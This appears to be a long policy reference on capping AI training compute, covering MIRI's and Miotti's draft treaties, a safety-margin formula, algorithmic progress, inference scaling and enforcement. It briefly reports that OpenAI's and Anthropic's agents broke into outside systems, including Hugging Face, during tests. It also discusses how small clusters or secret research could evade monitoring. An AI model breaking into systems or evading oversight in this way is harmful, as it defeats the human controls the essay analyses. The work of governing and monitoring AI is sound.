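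If the European Commission leaves its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, it may have to supervise well over a hundred models by the end of 2028, many of them far behind the leading models. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, about 15 new models would qualify each year, and that number would stay roughly constant.

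A moving threshold would suit a regulator with limited staff, but it would stop covering models just because they had aged. If the largest training run grows four- to fivefold a year, a frontier model falls out of scope after about a year and a half, even though its skills haven't changed. A ban based on a moving threshold would therefore permit any skill once the leading companies' models had advanced far enough beyond it.

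The table shows how many training runs a cap would forbid if AI development otherwise continued as expected. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would forbid about two models by the end of 2026 and 27 by the end of 2028, which gives some idea of how quickly industry opposition would grow. But whether a cap works depends on the models below it, and both forecasts cover these poorly. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 were prominent enough to be included in the dataset it used for its projection.

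### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The Commission adds that a list of capabilities, though closer to what matters, would require every small company to run tests to find out whether the law applied to it. It still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may add benchmarks later.

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep overtaking much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and a lot of improvement comes from better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at the time of use, which a count of training FLOP mostly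 leaves out. She also objects that governments chose their numbers without good evidence that risk rises sharply at those points. If governments still want thresholds, she recommends that they adjust the numbers over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

The record of coding agents since 2024 mostly supports Hooker. A regulator who ranked DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B by FLOP, for example, would have examined Llama first, although DeepSeek-V3 was much better at repairing code.

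Compute is more useful for identifying which companies are at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had models above 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who started with those companies would have found most of the leading agents of 2024 and 2025, but would have missed Kimi K2 and the small models that followed.

The two sides partly agree. Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy, and want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The two sides mainly disagree about whether compute is good enough for the first step. It probably is for a threshold, because later evaluations can correct the mistakes, but they can't do that for a cap.

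## Caps at 10^24 FLOP and below

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is too high to have stopped any AI agent with a published compute estimate. Two draft treaties set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. Andrea Miotti wrote one in 2023, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the other in November 2025. MIRI's draft is much more detailed, and the team has explained how it chose its numbers.

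### What MIRI's agreement forbids

Article I of the draft forbids developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above its FLOP limits as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer intended.

Article IV applies three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
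- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model made before the agreement took effect.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval in advance.

American and Chinese inspectors must both approve such a run in writing at the training site. The coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model starts to show worrying abilities.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let the permitted runs produce more capable models. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) quotes Article VIII as covering training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for systems approaching superintelligence. The article also covers more efficient AI chips and ways to spread one training run over many sites. Signatories would have to ban some of this research and let the technical body monitor the rest. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis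 would stay legal.

MIRI kept all three limits in the 2026 summary, although Alibaba had released small coding agents trained with well under 10^24 FLOP in the meantime. The draft does let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to it.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

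MIRI points out that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train ASI, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Companies can use scaling laws to estimate from small experiments how well a larger model will predict text. To forecast a dangerous skill, they would also have to link text prediction to a benchmark score, and that score to what the model can do in the real world. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both have been improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions may become possible once a halt has frozen algorithms and data quality. The first cap would therefore have to be set before there is good evidence about where to set it.

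Setting a cap too high is also worse than setting it too low, because a low cap deprives the world of useful AI, while a high one could allow irreversible harm. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It adds that the frontier models of 2025 already seemed close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

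This is a good argument for a low cap, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^22. MIRI says that its numbers are uncertain and that it isn't tied to them. Governments that adopted them would be "taking a gamble that with pre-agreement algorithms and pre-agreement data quality" 10^24 FLOP is too little for ASI. Anyone may train with less than 10^22 FLOP unobserved, so the agreement also fails if secret research makes that amount enough for ASI.

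Another reason is delay. MIRI, writing in late 2025, imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. If the compute needed for a given skill falls threefold a year, the rate MIRI cited, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 when MIRI wrote. MIRI already suspected a faster rate. At the 20-fold a year that its researcher Aaron Scher later estimated, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, roughly the range from GPT-4's training compute to Grok 3's. That would close most of the gap MIRI had left between its cap and the frontier.

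The last main consideration, monitoring, favors a higher limit, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight. It concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, the largest that the draft leaves alone, but hopes that a cheat might be caught during the two years such a cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

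MIRI wrote this before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. MIRI had described the frontier models of 2025 as not yet dangerous in the sense of being anything close to ASI. The break-ins don't refute that, but they make it harder to argue that dangerous autonomy is still far off. They don't show what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do, because outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train the models involved.

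### Miotti's treaty and *A Narrow Path*

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, set the "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and the "Danger Threshold", where regulation begins, at 10^21 FLOP. By the arithmetic MIRI uses, 16 H100s would reach 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours, so far more developers would have to prove that they follow safety rules.

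Miotti's ban is also wider than MIRI's, because states would have to prohibit possessing and using AI systems above the limit as well as developing them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was 21 times the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, partly because nobody can take back weights that are already public.

Miotti's treaty is weaker than MIRI's on algorithms. It defines "algorithmic improvement" but doesn't restrict research on it. Instead, states would review the compute thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a cap of about 10^23 FLOP in late 2025 would be as strict as 10^24 was in late 2023. MIRI's cap is therefore looser than Miotti's was, even though both are 10^24 FLOP.

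The treaty also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute. This covers cases where the threshold is too high, but it brings back the problem of proving what a model can do before anyone has trained it.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to deal with the risk of extinction for at least 20 years. It calls for strict licences for models above a certain size. In a separate brief, ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. Developers could train above that threshold after presenting a detailed plan for reducing risks.

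The plan also has conditions that don't depend on FLOP. The blogger starship006 (2024) lists four: no AIs that improve AIs, none that can break out of their environment, none that are unbounded, and none whose general intelligence could become superhuman. Read literally, the first condition would forbid Qwen3-Coder-Next, because Alibaba used AI agents to build its practice environments and a larger model to write some of its training text. starship006 objects that the conditions are fairly costly and that meeting them would probably require unpopular measures. This seems plausible for the first condition, since Moonshot and Zhipu also used AI to produce training data.

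### Which useful agents would have been legal to train

The table shows how a ban at each level would apply to the main cases. It counts the compute used to train each model but not any teacher model. Claude's figure is Epoch AI's imputed estimate, and the two gpt-oss figures are based on OpenAI's chip-hours. The others are calculated from parameter and token counts, and the token counts for the two Qwen3.6 models are assumed.

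| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Ban above 10^24 | Ban above 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | October 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | July 2025 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Illegal | Illegal |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 2 to 5 × 10^24, possibly less | Probably illegal | Illegal |
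| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | below 8 × 10^23 | Legal | Probably illegal |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Early 2026 | 3 to 7 × 10^23 | Legal | Illegal |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 2.7 to 6.5 × 10^23 | Probably legal | Illegal |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 2.4 to 5.8 × 10^24 | Illegal | Illegal |

If a ban at 10^24 FLOP had been in force all along, the first useful coding agent on this list that a developer could legally have trained was gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released it nine and a half months after agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved half of SWE-bench Verified, and three months before MIRI published its draft. To show where its cap lies, MIRI names DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which it puts at four and five times the limit, but not gpt-oss-20b.

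As with a ban at 10^25, the real delay could have been longer without larger models to learn from, or shorter because developers would have designed their models to fit under the cap. Qwen3-Coder-480B would have been legal if trained on 4.8 trillion tokens instead of 7.5 trillion, though it might have been a somewhat worse agent.

Judging by published scores, a training cap of 10^24 FLOP would so far have prevented models from completing half of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model known to have done so, took at least 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

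A ban at 10^23 FLOP would probably have stopped every agent in the table, but only narrowly, since the lowest estimate is 2.7 × 10^23. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens, a little over a third of what Alibaba used to pretrain the base of Qwen3-Coder-Next. Nobody has shown that such a short run can produce a useful agent, but no law has given developers a reason to try, and a factor of 2.7 is small compared with recent yearly progress.

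MIRI's agreement might have stopped small agents that the cap allowed, because runs under the cap could still need approval. All the models in the table took more than 10^22 FLOP, so each would have needed approval, and inspectors may approve only listed techniques. The draft counts ways of generating and selecting data as techniques, so if it had taken effect in November 2025, inspectors could have refused Alibaba's process for building 800,000 practice environments.

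### What the post-training limit leaves open

The limit on Qwen3-Coder-Next would also have depended on when its base model was made. Alibaba had released that base, Qwen3-Next, by November 2025. If the agreement had taken effect then, all further work on the base would have counted as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. The mid-training took an estimated 3.6 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the reinforcement learning perhaps another 3 × 10^22, so the total could have been above or below the limit.

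For reinforcement learning alone, the limit leaves a lot of room. At 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from it, a developer with a limit of F FLOP and N active parameters can use

tokens = F / (8 × N).

Kimi K2, which was already a useful agent, has 32.6 billion active parameters, so 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 380 billion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that is 3.8 million attempts at coding tasks, more than twice the number of tasks Alibaba collected for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

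A smaller model needs even less compute. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, so a developer could give it about 4 million such attempts without reaching 10^22 FLOP, where oversight begins. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the 5% to 20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, they would take 18 to 73 days. A company with half a million dollars of chips could do this legally, as long as it used no forbidden methods.

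The draft's definitions also leave unclear whether the compute from several post-training runs on the same model is counted together. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but they wouldn't see a series of smaller runs.

### Superintelligence and frozen algorithms

MIRI could accept all of these results and still defend its cap, because its main aim is to prevent ASI, which it distinguishes from preventing any advance beyond current models. Someone worried about job losses might want to prevent any advance, since even slightly better agents could affect employment. MIRI keeps the cap below the frontier only as a precaution, because nobody knows how far above the frontier the danger begins. A coding agent trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP therefore doesn't mean that MIRI's policy has failed, just as Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't mean that Aguirre's had.

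New agents below the cap also add little to what people could do without them, because the agreement leaves older and stronger models in use. Stopping Qwen3-Coder-Next would therefore have protected hardly anyone.

MIRI's other defence is that it meant the cap to work alongside the research ban. The compute needed for coding agents fell so fast while thousands of researchers were free to improve methods and data. If the ban froze both, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would keep limiting AI to the same level of capability. The ban might not work, but it is unfair to judge the cap as if MIRI had proposed it alone.

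This defence is weaker for the time before the agreement takes effect, when nothing is frozen. During each month of negotiation, researchers improve the methods that will be legal afterwards, and developers add stronger models to those that people may keep.

Coding agents could also make it harder to keep algorithms frozen. MIRI singles out automated AI research as a skill that, if it became widespread, would make research restrictions harder to verify. An agent that can write and test software already has part of that skill. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. The agreement mostly doesn't control use. Useful agents therefore matter to MIRI's plan mainly because they could help with secret research, and the large models that the agreement exempts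 are a bigger problem in this respect than the small ones under the cap.

### Lost value, existing law and enforcement

MIRI itself says that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". People could keep using existing models, so the loss would be future improvements, such as cheaper and more reliable agents. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP, but these don't cover general-purpose models, where much of the benefit comes from uses that nobody listed in advance.

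The cap would burden smaller organizations as well as giant companies. A run at the cap costs around a million dollars, and according to MIRI, 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. Any lab with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. According to the draft, even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies such costs. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand will consider the precaution very expensive, and compute estimates can't settle that disagreement.

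A commenter under MIRI's post raises another objection, that the cap may meet resistance because it is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. MIRI's proposal is also stricter because it would forbid training above the cap, while the existing laws require paperwork and safety measures. But the commenter also thinks that governments' retreats from their own AI rules may persuade people that a stricter halt is needed while regulators work out what they are doing.

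The same commenter thinks lawmakers chose their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety, and MIRI agrees that its post can contribute safety analysis. The commenter's view of lawmakers seems fair, since the European Commission chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. A limit far below those in current law is also not unusual for arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of existing large warships.

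MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It describes a path that begins with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The United States and China would then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training. This gradual path is more realistic, but it makes the estimated delay of one to two years seem short, and a longer delay would call for a lower cap.

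Another commenter under MIRI's post points out that a lower cap is harder to enforce. The commenter thinks ASI could possibly be trained with only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, and argues that a plan shouldn't depend on policing such small training runs because no government could do it. MIRI partly shares this worry, and its draft gives it as a reason for restricting research. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

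Caps become hard to enforce well above 10^20 FLOP. According to the notes on MIRI's draft, inspectors could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. It is unclear whether they could easily find those with 1,000 chips, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23. A government that lowered the cap to 10^23 to stop the small coding agents would therefore have to monitor much smaller clusters too. For a violation to still take two years, it would have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 H100s to between one and two.

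## How large a safety margin a cap needs

The lower a cap is, the harder it is to enforce, so governments need some idea of how low it has to be. The following formula is this reference's own. It starts with the compute at first appearance of a skill and divides it by everything that might later let someone reach the skill with less:

cap = C / (U × E × A^T)

- C is the estimated training compute of the first model with the skill.
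- U is the error in that estimate, since the true figure may be lower.
- E is the later elicitation gain, meaning what better scaffolds, prompts and light fine-tuning add to a model after training, expressed as a multiple of training compute.
- A is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for the skill falls.
- T is the number of years of progress that the cap has to absorb.

Everything below the line multiplied together is the safety margin.

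If the skill is solving half of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's imputed training compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives C = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the average error of Epoch's method gives U = 2.2. Davidson and colleagues found that most enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, so E = 5 is a modest choice. With T = 2, the result depends on A.

| Yearly factor A | Safety margin | Cap (FLOP) |
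|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 8 × 10^21 |

### Counting the same progress twice

The caps for A = 10 and A = 20 are probably stricter than necessary, because E and A partly measure the same gains. If a developer finds a better way to train small models to check their work, the improvement can count in E as post-training and again in A as a smaller model with the same score.

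How much A and E overlap depends on the source of A. The threefold rate from Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, so it needs a separate allowance for later improvements. According to Epoch AI, MIRI's estimate includes some post-training, and Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year is meant to include all of it. With A = 10, it therefore makes sense to set E to 1, which gives a cap of about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

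That is within a factor of about two of the result for A = 3 and E = 5. The two are close because a one-off gain of 5, spread over two years, is a factor of 2.2 a year, which raises a threefold annual rate to 6.7-fold. Epoch also lists an informal estimate by Anthropic, given without reasoning, that post-training alone improves threefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain from pretraining, that would be ninefold a year.

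Setting E to 1 is slightly optimistic, because someone who trains a model at the end of the two years can still give it a better scaffold the year after, and A doesn't cover that improvement.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the cap of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and changes one input at a time. The range for U is the 90% range of Epoch's method, and the range for A is Ho's 80% interval. The ranges for E and T are illustrative.

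| Input | Range | Resulting cap (FLOP) | Highest cap divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1.1 to 5.0 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 7.2 × 10^22 | 4.5 |
| E | 1 to 20 | 1.6 × 10^23 to 8.2 × 10^21 | 20 |
| A | 2 to 50 | 4.1 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^21 | 625 |
| T | 1 to 5 years | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^20 | 10,000 |

Time and the rate of progress matter far more than the other inputs. If Anthropic published the exact compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and it matched Epoch's estimate, U would drop to 1 and the cap could be 2.2 times higher. At tenfold progress a year, only about four months of progress would offset that increase.

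T also counts from the date when the skill first appeared, which is earlier than a negotiator might expect. A two-year margin for a skill from October 2024 therefore runs out in October 2026. For a cap on the same skill to last until October 2028, T has to be 4. The cap would then be 4 × 10^22 FLOP with A = 3 and E = 5, or 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP with A = 10 and E = 1. By MIRI's arithmetic, the 16 H100 chips that its draft leaves unmonitored could reach the lower cap in a little over a day.

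### How long the proposed caps would have lasted

Solving the formula for T gives the time until a given cap has no margin left:

T = log(C / (U × E × cap)) / log A

| Cap (FLOP) | A = 3, E = 5 | A = 10, E = 1 | A = 20, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 or 10^27 | None | None | None |
| 10^25 | None | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10^24 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 11 months |
| 10^23 | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
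| 10^22 | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.5 years |

These times also start in October 2024. Caps of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP are above the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they have no margin for this skill. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 36 times lower than the estimate, a margin predicted to last about a year. It would have lasted nine and a half months, until OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b. That is shorter than the predicted time in any column.

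After two years, the lowest estimate for a model that solves half of SWE-bench Verified is about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, for two of Alibaba's small models. The compute needed has therefore fallen about 133-fold since Claude, or 11.5-fold a year. A cap of 3.6 × 10^23, the result for A = 3, might already have failed, while one of 1.6 × 10^23 would still have held, though narrowly.

Under a real cap, developers would have tried harder to save training FLOP, so this check makes caps look more effective than they would be. But developers would also have had weaker models to learn from, which biases the check in the opposite direction.

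### Choosing the skill to prevent

Solving half of SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example because the data are good, but few people want to ban agents that fix Python bugs. A government is more likely to worry about an agent that can break into networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

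A cap aimed at that skill would presumably start from a higher C, but OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the model involved. If the model used 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives a cap of 4.5 × 10^23 with U = 2.2, E = 1, A = 10 and T = 2. If it used 10^27, the cap could be 4.5 × 10^24, and MIRI's limit would hold for about 2.7 years.

U should be higher than 2.2 when outsiders can only guess at a model's training compute. Estimates that Epoch labels "speculative" may be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. With U = 31, the cap for a 10^27 model falls to 3.2 × 10^23. That is 14 times lower than with U = 2.2, a difference of more than a year of progress at tenfold a year. For a new and dangerous skill, a regulator would therefore gain a lot from requiring the developer to disclose its training compute.

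A cap can also aim to prevent more than the harmful act itself. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a harmful model, or if someone could modify it to do so. That could include an agent that poses no direct threat but speeds up AI research. Such an agent may take much less compute to train than a model that can cause a catastrophe directly, so a cap meant to prevent both would have to be lower.

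For superintelligence, the formula's C is unknown. The largest training run with a published estimate, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, didn't produce it, and MIRI's cap is 500 times lower. If a run of that size with the methods of mid-2025 had been just short of superintelligence, tenfold progress a year would lower the compute needed to the level of the cap in 2.7 years. The cap would last longer if the real requirement is far higher, which is possible. The relevant A could also be lower, because developers can't copy a skill that no model has.

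### Whether a cap slows algorithmic progress

So far the formula has treated A as fixed, but researchers need compute to test new methods, and a cap might slow them down. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and earlier versions of these models. For each one, he added up the FLOP used in the original paper's experiments.

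Many of the compute totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP because they are faster ways to do the same arithmetic and can be checked without a full training run. Testing them at scale can still take many chips.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Both limits are much tighter than a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The cap is also looser because it applies to each run separately, whereas Barnett compared his limits with the total compute for all of a paper's experiments.

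However, the compute used to develop new methods is growing. Among innovations that required a significant amount, compute use rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at this level may then slow progress.

His totals leave out failed experiments, later tests on bigger models and everything that closed companies keep secret, so actual compute use was higher. But researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on bad ideas, so they could need less. The study also covers only pretraining, while post-training and practice tasks account for much of the recent progress in coding agents.

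Gundlach and colleagues expect a bigger effect. They attribute most past gains to methods that work better at scale, so they think limits on compute, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" progress. They estimate that a developer who still trained with 10^16 FLOP might have gained only 20-fold from a decade of new methods, compared with a gain of several thousand-fold at the scale of 2023.

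Limits on compute could also stop researchers from recognising good methods, because some of the best look unimpressive in small experiments. Many other ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 and is quoted in Epoch's essay. Without large runs, researchers would struggle to tell which methods work at large scale.

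Not all the evidence supports an effect of scale this large. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their statistical model in which the benefit of extra parameters and data could change over time, and found that it hardly changed. They used data from published models rather than controlled experiments, so they could have missed the effect.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further than Gundlach and colleagues by modeling the time horizon as growing in proportion to the growth of compute. Taken literally, the model implies that the time horizon would stop growing if compute did. But the forecast uses OpenAI's total spending on compute, and a cap on single training runs would still let a company buy more chips and run more experiments below the limit.

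A lasting cap would also give researchers a reason to find methods that work well in small runs, as university labs already do. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that methods have worked best in large runs because companies were planning them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some advances don't depend on compute, so even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop language models from improving.

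A cap near 10^24 FLOP would therefore probably slow progress at the frontier more than it slows catch-up. Followers work below the cap anyway, and better data and practice environments take little training compute to build. If the cap halved A from 10 to 5, the two-year result would rise fourfold, from 1.6 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But nobody has yet observed such a slowdown, so setting a higher cap in advance to allow for it would be unwise.

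### What a research ban could do

A ban on research into better training methods, like the one in MIRI's draft, targets A directly. If it worked completely, T would stop growing when the ban took effect, and the cap would only have to allow for progress made before then. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

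The ban has to prevent sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Unlike steady progress, a secret discovery of that size could come with little warning. It would use up about 1.8 years of margin at A = 3, or ten months at A = 10.

They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, since a new method would be evidence of illegal research. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and a state may be as unwilling to let inspectors into a classified research programme as into a military data centre.

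AI systems that do research would weaken the ban further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would start to accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index made AI research 15% more productive. It puts the gain per point since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, though this has risen lately.

The same paper describes a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying people. Today's agents therefore don't seem able to replace a banned research community just by running for longer. Both results are rough, and the agents will improve.

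### Inference as a substitute for training

Even with A at 1, a developer could train a model below the cap and then let it reason for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb. Ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, so he counts each factor of ten in inference as 0.7 of a factor of ten in training. In symbols, if a user multiplies inference by I,

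equivalent training compute = actual training compute × I^0.7.

With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would gain a factor of about 630 and perform almost like one trained with 10^27. That would cancel the whole difference between MIRI's cap and Aguirre's. Even a hundredfold increase is worth a factor of 25, five times the value of E in the worked example. (E already includes some extra inference, so the formula shouldn't have both in full.)

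Ord warns against relying too much on this rule. Extra inference helps most on long tasks that need methodical reasoning and have answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Many techniques reach a plateau where more inference stops helping, so a GPT-4-level model might gain nothing from most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were quickly finding ways around these plateaus, and OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

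For agents the gains look smaller, judging by METR's test of Claude Code with extra tokens and its training-speed experiment.

Inference also costs money on every task. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. An attacker with one valuable target might pay for that, but a company that wants to run a million cheap agents can't. A cap could therefore still limit how widely people use a skill after inference has made it possible. *The Closing Window* adds that if the dangerous amount of inference requires a large cluster, inspectors may already be watching it.

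Ord considers a two-part threshold. It would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower line, perhaps 10^24, whose post-training lets them make good use of extra inference. He acknowledges that this would be more complicated and have fewer clear lines. Someone would have to judge which kinds of post-training count.

Governments could instead control inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement that a training threshold is useful for initial screening but can't work alone, and sorts possible inference controls into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It argues that engineers have designed such controls without a legal framework, while policy writers have proposed duties without saying how to enforce them. Inference controls would also restrict the use of current AI, which MIRI's draft mostly allows.

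### Weights that already exist

No margin helps against a model that people have already downloaded, such as Kimi K2. For skills that public models already have, a limit on further training of those models matters more than the cap.

Models that a company has kept private are a problem too. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window*. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save it at regular intervals. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not prove to a foreign government that it had done so.

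A cap can only prevent a skill from becoming available if governments impose it before anyone trains a model that has the skill. The model behind the Hugging Face intrusion already exists, but a cap based on its training compute could still stop other developers from building their own version. That has some value as long as nobody steals or releases the original.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

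Most of the margin comes from T, which governments can reduce by revising the cap more often. At A = 10, a cap that has to last two years needs a factor of 100 for progress. A cap revised every six months needs a factor of only 3.2, provided each revision takes effect immediately. More frequent revisions would let governments start with a higher cap and forbid fewer harmless models in the first year.

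The concern that algorithmic progress could weaken compute caps is as old as the caps. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a single international body to develop advanced AI, said that its monitoring would have to adapt to better algorithms and that a compute threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper.

A fixed schedule for lowering the cap would avoid a new negotiation each time. If the cap fell at the same rate as the compute needed, it would go from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years at A = 3, or in two years at A = 10. But nobody knows A well enough to write the schedule. The cap could fail unnoticed if it fell too slowly, or ban useful models unnecessarily if it fell too fast.

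Enforcement would have to become stricter at the same pace. After two years at A = 10, the limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one, and inspectors would have to look for gaming computers. A falling cap therefore only postpones the problem by a few years unless research also slows.

### Adding capability tests

Testing the models that a cap allows would make a smaller margin less risky. MIRI's draft makes this possible by letting inspectors request copies of a model during any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Governments could then accept a somewhat higher cap, because the tests might reveal a mistake in A before the model was finished.

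The tests would need to be far better than most current ones. *The Closing Window* points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can reliably translate a score into a level of risk. Testers also face the problem that E represents. GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench rose ninefold with a better scaffold, so a quick test of a new model might miss a dangerous skill that someone finds a year later. Thorough testing takes skilled people, time and a lot of inference, and it could cost small developers more than the training run.

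If inspectors find the skill only at the end of training, the government has to guard the weights or trust the developer to guard them. Tests during the run reduce that risk but don't remove it, since a developer may be able to add the missing skill later with a little post-training.

The results would still help set the next cap. Inspectors would know the exact training compute of every model they tested, so U would be close to 1 for those models, and they could measure A from year to year. If a model trained at half the cap came close to the forbidden skill, they would have reason to lower the cap immediately instead of waiting for the scheduled date.
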